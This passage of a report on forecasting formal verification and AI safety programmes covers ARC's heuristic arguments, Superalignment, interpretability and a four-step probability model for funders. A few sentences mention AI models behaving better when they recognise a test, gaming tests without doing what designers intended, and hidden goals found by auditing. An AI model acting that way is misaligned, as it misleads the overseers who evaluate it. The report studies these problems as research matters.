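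It will be hard to say whether Anthropic has met its goal. "By 2027" could mean the beginning of the year or the end. More importantly, nobody can tell whether a method finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Leike's post suggests that interpretability was not yet the main way to assess models in early 2026. He called automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving, the best overall measure of alignment. Researchers used interpretability for a supporting question, whether the models behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested.

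### ARC's heuristic arguments

ARC, a small non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looked for something weaker than a proof that could still be used to estimate how often an AI system will fail. Suppose a system causes an accident only when two of its components make a mistake on the same input, and each makes a mistake on one input in 10,000. If the mistakes have no known connection, a sensible estimate of the accident rate is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. Testers would need hundreds of millions of random inputs to measure a rate that low. If someone then finds that the same inputs tend to cause mistakes in both components, the estimate must rise, perhaps to as much as one in 10,000.

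Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this way of reasoning the presumption of independence, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Mathematicians use it informally, for example to estimate how many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. ARC wanted an algorithm that could take such arguments about any mathematical quantity, including a neural network's output, and return a reasonable estimate. The paper set no deadline and left open whether such an algorithm exists.

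Heuristic arguments would avoid one of the main obstacles to proving things about neural networks. A proof that a failure is rare has to rule out every way in which the network's parts might combine to cause it. With a heuristic argument, researchers can assume that the parts do not combine in this way until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The conclusion may then change when new information appears, so a heuristic argument could not provide the kind of guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted.

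ARC has tested related methods on small language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating how often a model would produce a very unlikely word. The first, which is closer to a heuristic argument, fitted a simple description to the network's internal values and used it to estimate the chance of extreme cases. The second tried inputs that were more likely to produce the word, then corrected the estimate for that bias. Both beat random sampling, but the second did better.

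By late 2025 ARC was working towards a more limited target, which was to use a network's structure to make estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its progress was mainly on networks with random weights, which are easier to analyse than trained ones. ARC had not found the general algorithm, but it was still looking and had not missed a deadline.

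### Where specifications and models matter

The four programmes depend to different degrees on the precise specifications and faithful models that made program verification difficult.

| Programme | What people have to specify | What has to match reality |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What counts as a good decision or a safe response to correction | The idealised agent and the AI systems people actually build |
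| Superalignment | Training signals and tests, but no formal definition of alignment | Results on tasks people can check and behaviour on tasks they cannot |
| Interpretability | Which internal patterns count as a problem | The explanation and the network's real calculations |
| Heuristic arguments | Which outputs count as failures, and which inputs to expect | The expected inputs and those the system meets in use |

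Agent foundations is the closest of these programmes to the early work on program verification, although MIRI's researchers were still trying to work out what to specify. Their theory also differed greatly from the AI being built. It described agents that reason explicitly about their goals, whereas developers built powerful AI by training neural networks whose reasoning nobody had designed. This difference makes the theorems harder to apply but does not make them false.

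ARC's approach also needs a precise definition of failure, and its estimates can be badly wrong if the system meets unexpected inputs. To reduce the need for a definition, ARC has considered flagging any behaviour that seems to arise for a different reason than it did in training. A reviewer would then have to decide whether each flagged case was harmful, so false alarms could become as serious a problem as they were for the developers of Astrée.

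Of these programmes, Superalignment least resembles program verification. Its plan relied on experiments and on persuading other researchers, so it could make progress without a formal definition of what people want. It still faced a form of the specification gap, because an AI trained to score well on a test may learn to pass the test without doing what its designers intended. Leike's trouble with fuzzy tasks suggests that this is hardest to avoid when people cannot agree on the right answer or recognise it.

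Interpretability research depends more on a faithful model of the network than on a complete specification. A researcher can look for signs of a hidden goal without defining everything a good AI should do. A model of a network is also easier to test than a theory of how people or viruses behave, because researchers with access to the network can read every number in it, change one, and run it again to see whether the output changes as they predicted.

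## What the cases share and how to forecast from them

Most of the programmes described so far ran into one of four problems: people could not state precisely what they wanted, the mathematics did not match the real system, the proofs took too much labour, or too few people used the result. A forecaster can estimate the chance of overcoming each problem separately, though the history of program verification is a better guide to some than to others.

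### Promises and results

The table lists the main public promises and what came of them by December 2026.

| Project or forecast | Promise | Deadline | What was delivered | Delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's NASA project (1970) | Practical program proof | 1973 | Theory and early tools | About 25 years, in narrow fields | Labour |
| Dijkstra's forecast (1972) | Virtually bug-free systems at a fraction of the cost | Before 1980 | No such general change | Over 45 years so far | Changing how programmers work |
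| SIFT (1970s) | A flight computer proved correct | None public; claimed nearly complete in 1982 | Proof of part of the design | Not finished | Gaps in the proof and faulty specifications |
| Security kernels (1970s) | "Penetration-proof" military computers | None firm | A few design proofs; the first full proof of a kernel's code in 2009 | 30 years from Schell's 1979 claim | Labour, then lack of buyers |
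| VIPER (1986) | A chip proved to match its specification | Advertised as done in 1987 | One complete link out of three | Not finished | Unfinished links |
| Hoare and Misra's repository (2005) | Over a million lines of checked code | 2025 | Roughly that scale, mostly for freedom from crashes | About a year | Labour, until AI wrote the proofs |
| Superalignment (2023) | A solution to the core problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | Some experiments before OpenAI closed the team | Not yet due | Loss of company support |
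| AI theorem proving (2024) | Proofs at the level of human PhDs | About 2026 | Achieved | None | None |

Averaging these delays would be of little use, because they range from zero to more than 45 years. The promise that came true on time was only about theorem proving, where a proof checker can check every attempt immediately. Dijkstra's forecast, which has the longest delay, could come true only if programmers everywhere changed how they worked.

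The table omits Intel's arithmetic proofs, Paris metro line 14 and Airbus's use of Astrée because nobody made a famous forecast about them. Leaving them out makes the record look worse than it was.

### How long software technologies take to mature

The delays may have occurred because all software technologies spread slowly. *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) traced ideas that researchers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, including formal verification, structured programming and Unix. According to the summary in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998), a technology typically took 15 to 20 years to go from a basic concept to the point where it could spread widely. The fastest took 11 years, the slowest took 23, and the mean was 17.

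This finding fits program verification badly. Counted from Hoare's 1969 paper, the mean falls in 1986 and the slowest case in 1992. But Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, recalls that in 1985 the proof assistant he used had no negative numbers or decimal notation, so he could not write 2 + 2 = 4. Other computer scientists regarded the field as a joke. It was only much later that *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, could compare the largest proof projects in scale to large software projects.

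The finding holds better for narrower technologies. Intel took about fourteen years to go from its first demonstration to using proof as the main check on part of a processor. Paulson remembers hardware verification becoming practical in the decade after 1985, while software verification seemed "stuck in the doldrums".

Redwine and Riddle's definition of a technology is part of the problem. Pfleeger called it imprecise, and their list included an Air Force regulation as well as programming methods. She also argued that researchers should measure how far a technology has spread among the people it suits, not among all programmers. By that standard, proof has done well in processor arithmetic, even though most programmers have never used it.

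The study also could not measure the full delay of the slowest technologies, because in 1985 an idea from the 1960s was at most 25 years old.

Seventeen years is therefore a reasonable first guess for a single tool with a definite group of users, but not for a whole field. Even for a single tool, it may now be too long, because AI quickly became good at writing proofs between 2025 and 2026.

### Who doubts a technology least

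Forecasters usually have to rely on what other people tell them about a technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that people who use or sponsor a technology without producing it doubt it least. Its producers doubt it more because they know its weak points, and outsiders and supporters of rival technologies doubt it most. A graph of doubt against distance from the technology therefore dips in the middle, which gives the idea its name.

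VIPER fits this pattern well, since Cohn was much franker about the proof's limits than the company selling the chip was. SIFT fits less well, because SRI's own researchers overstated what they had proved. McCarthy and Dijkstra do not fit at all, because they helped produce the technology and were too optimistic.

A likely reason is that the certainty trough describes trust in something that already exists. Researchers may be frank about the faults of a finished proof and still be too hopeful about the next one, especially if they need money for it. The trough helps explain why customers misunderstood VIPER, but not why Dijkstra's date was wrong. For a forecaster, the people who wrote the proofs are probably the best source on what has already been proved, but their estimate of when they will finish deserves less trust.

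### Exaggerated claims and the reaction to them

*Splitting the Difference* (Shapiro, 1997) reviewed 25 years of debate in computing journals and trade magazines. Shapiro found that software specialists kept looking for a single best solution, and that sweeping claims for each candidate often provoked "an equal and opposite reaction".

Hoare's statements show how much the claims varied. In 1971 he wrote that proving a program while writing it was "hardly more laborious" than ordinary testing. A year later he admitted that proof was already laborious for small programs and that applying it directly to large ones was out of the question. By 1981 he was claiming that programmers could prove a program correct with as much certainty as an engineer has that a bridge will not fall down. Shapiro objected that bridge engineers have never had complete certainty, which is one reason they include safety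 margins.

The reaction was just as strong. De Millo and colleagues said verification was bound to fail, and Dijkstra called an early version of their argument "a very ugly paper". Maurer, defending verification, blamed the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on designers who had not tried to prove that it would stand. Shapiro pointed out that the designers had checked the bridge under its own weight and the expected traffic, but had not foreseen the effect of a crosswind of about forty miles an hour. A proof covering only the conditions they had thought of would not have saved the bridge.

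Structured programming, which Dijkstra had also promoted, met a similar response. One columnist wrote "Pardon me while I yawn", yet a comparison of programs at General Motors found the structured ones much easier to understand. The method was useful but did not end the software crisis.

Shapiro's account explains the tone of these disputes better than the delays. The US government kept funding security kernels after the 1979 critique, and proofs would have taken years of work whatever the critics wrote. Shapiro also acknowledged that people who write articles and letters to journals are self-selected, so the sources may make opinion look more divided than it was.

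Several people at the time took a middle position. Gerhart and Yelowitz, for instance, wanted both testing and proof, and later experience has supported them. But a moderate view of a method is not enough to forecast a date. Someone who rejected both "before 1980" and "never" would still not have known when to expect a verified kernel.

### A forecast in four steps

A forecaster can't derive a number for a new proposal from any of these explanations, but it helps to divide the proposal's promise into parts. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes programs that fail to meet their specification from programs whose specification is itself wrong. It is also useful to separate the specification from the model of the world, and to ask whether anyone will use the result.

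The promise then comes true only if four things happen before the deadline:

1. People write a specification that captures what they want.
2. They build a formal model that matches the real system closely enough.
3. Someone completes the proof.
4. The people who need the result adopt it.

The chance of all four is

```
P(specification)
  × P(model, given the specification)
  × P(proof, given the specification and the model)
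  × P(adoption, given all three)
```

A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the chance that people write a good specification of safe behaviour for an AI system is 0.3. The chance of a faithful model might be 0.25 overall but 0.5 if the specification exists, because anyone who could write it would have learned a great deal about the problem. The chance of both is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Using 0.25 instead would give 0.075, which is half the right answer.

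Engineers made a related mistake when they had several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. They assumed the teams' errors would be unrelated. Shapiro describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different versions failed on the same inputs surprisingly often. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

The next table compares a broad safety guarantee for AI with a proof that a parser never crashes. (A parser is a program that reads a file or message and works out its structure.) The numbers are illustrative, and the 0.2 for proof applies to the period before AI could write long proofs.

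| Step | Broad safety guarantee | Crash-free parser |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Faithful model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Proof | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adoption | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.012 | 0.086 |
| All four, with proof raised to 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.41 |

The parser gets 0.95 for specification because "never crashes" is easy to state, and 0.9 for the model because chip makers document how their processors behave. Adoption is much less certain, since a proof may cover a version of the program that few people run, as with the no-crash proofs of October 2026.

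Raising the proof step from 0.2 to 0.95 multiplies both results by 4.75. The parser's chance rises by about 32 percentage points and the safety guarantee's by 4.5. Even if proof were certain, the guarantee would have only a 6 percent chance, because 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.06. Better theorem provers could not raise it further, but doubling the chance of a good specification would double it.

Adding steps to this method can make almost anything look unlikely. If each step has a 0.8 probability of success, the probability that all succeed is 0.41 for four steps but only 0.17 for eight. A forecaster who splits a step should therefore assign each part a lower risk than the original step had. The steps also share one deadline, so the chance of finishing the proof falls if the specification takes most of the available time.

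The result is the probability that a project delivers everything it promised, so it doesn't measure the value of partial results. SRI's unfinished proof of SIFT, for instance, still exposed four design faults. A funder should estimate the value of such results separately.

### Objections to using this history

A forecaster who starts from the record of program verification is choosing a reference class, a set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. There are good reasons to distrust this choice.

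Famous failures are a biased sample. Historians and critics write about Dijkstra's forecast and VIPER because they went wrong in public, whereas a company that proves its divider correct attracts little attention. Failures could also be undercounted, because nobody keeps a list of the small verification projects that sponsors dropped without publishing anything. The success rate is unknown, and counting the cases in the first table would not give a good estimate of it.

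Critics have also forecast badly. *Is truth futureproof?* (2026) opens with the 1979 claim that verification was "bound to fail", then notes that the effort to put mathematics into proof assistants is more active than ever. More recently, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 the rapid progress of AI in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

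That example comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), which scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, though Todd writes only that AI "seems to have" solved it, because full validation could take years. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

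A different choice of forecasts gives a different verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By early September it had graded five, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code and join the workforce as agents, each by a certain date.

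The two results conflict less than they seem to. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, so many of their forecasts were nearly right but would fail a strict deadline. The subjects also differ. The prediction that came true was about a contest with clear scoring, while three of the four misses were about AI taking over people's work. Five predictions are too few to prove much, but Todd similarly reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

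However, people can buy a technology quickly long before it changes how most organisations work, and AI sales have grown fast. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, a level that superforecasters had not expected even by the end of the year.

Forecasts can also influence what happens. MacKenzie gives the example of Moore's Law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies planned their research and investment around it, which helped make it true. He also notes that adoption often improves a technology, because use brings experience and money for research. A funder who rejects every verification project because earlier ones failed may therefore help cause the next failure. This is a reason to be careful with pessimistic forecasts, but it does not justify raising the estimates, since many confident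 predictions about technology have failed despite generous funding.

### Weighing two reference classes

These objections are strongest for the proof step, so a forecaster does not have to choose one reference class for the whole promise. They could instead make two estimates for each step, one from the history of verification and one from recent AI progress, and then decide how much weight to give each.

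Forecasts should give AI progress the most weight where a computer can check success. AI has improved very quickly at such tasks, most clearly at proof. Forecasts should give AI progress less weight where success depends on physical experiments or on many people changing what they do. Specifications fall somewhere in between. AI can draft them, but the tests that Tolmach and Klaus cite suggest that it often gets the meaning wrong.

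For the broad safety guarantee, the calculation might look like this. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Step | From verification history | From AI progress | Weight on AI progress | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.3 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.35 |
| Faithful model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 25% | 0.55 |
| Proof | 0.2 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.875 |
| Adoption | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.45 |
| All four | 0.012 | 0.20 | | 0.076 |

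For the specification, the combined figure is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.35. The final forecast of 0.076 is about six times the forecast from the old record alone and well under half the forecast from AI progress alone. People may reasonably choose different weights, but the table shows where they disagree. For instance, someone who expects AI to become good at modelling biology would raise only the weight for the model.

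If a team produced a specification that survived determined attempts to find loopholes, the 0.35 would rise to nearly 1 and the forecast total to about 0.22. If AI then failed to improve at building models for several years, the total should fall again.

Forecasts need particular care in how they weight adoption. Pfleeger drew on research by Everett Rogers, who divided users of a new technology into groups, from the adventurous 2.5 percent who try it first to the 16 percent who hold out longest. In Pfleeger's account, personal contact works best with the first group, when the risk is high, and compulsory rules work with the last, when the evidence is already convincing. The Orange Book and Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 relied on rules while the evidence was still thin, and Pfleeger cited Britain's requirement for formal methods as an example. Plans for a global standard requiring proofs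 from powerful AI systems face the same difficulty.

AI systems can help with the estimates. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, which used to take a team of superforecasters several weeks and thousands of dollars. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and three of the four steps here are conditional. It would be sensible to use AI forecasts as a second opinion on those three steps, and to trust them more on simple questions with deadlines, such as whether a named team will publish a specification by next June.

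### Checks for a new proposal

A funder can do much of this work before awarding any money:

- Ask the applicants to write part of the specification. Then look for the most useless system that would satisfy it, as Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended. If a system that does nothing would pass, the specification needs more work before anyone pays for proofs.
- Ask for a list of everything the proof will assume, and how someone will test each assumption, as Intel's verifiers did with theirs.
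- Ask what a finished pilot on a real system cost. Dijkstra's forecast lacked such figures. Where AI writes the proofs, an estimate from a year ago is probably too high.
- Consider what commercial AI will be able to do by the time the money is spent. ARIA changed its programme for this reason.
- Find a user who will say what they would pay for the result, or which existing tests they would drop. A law or standard that might one day create demand is much weaker evidence.
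- Talk to the people who write the proofs without their managers present, and ask which parts are unfinished.
- Agree on a result that an outsider can judge, with a date. The bet over the unpickable lock is a good model.
- Ask what would be left if the project stopped halfway. McCarthy's NASA project, for example, missed its aim but helped pay for LCF.
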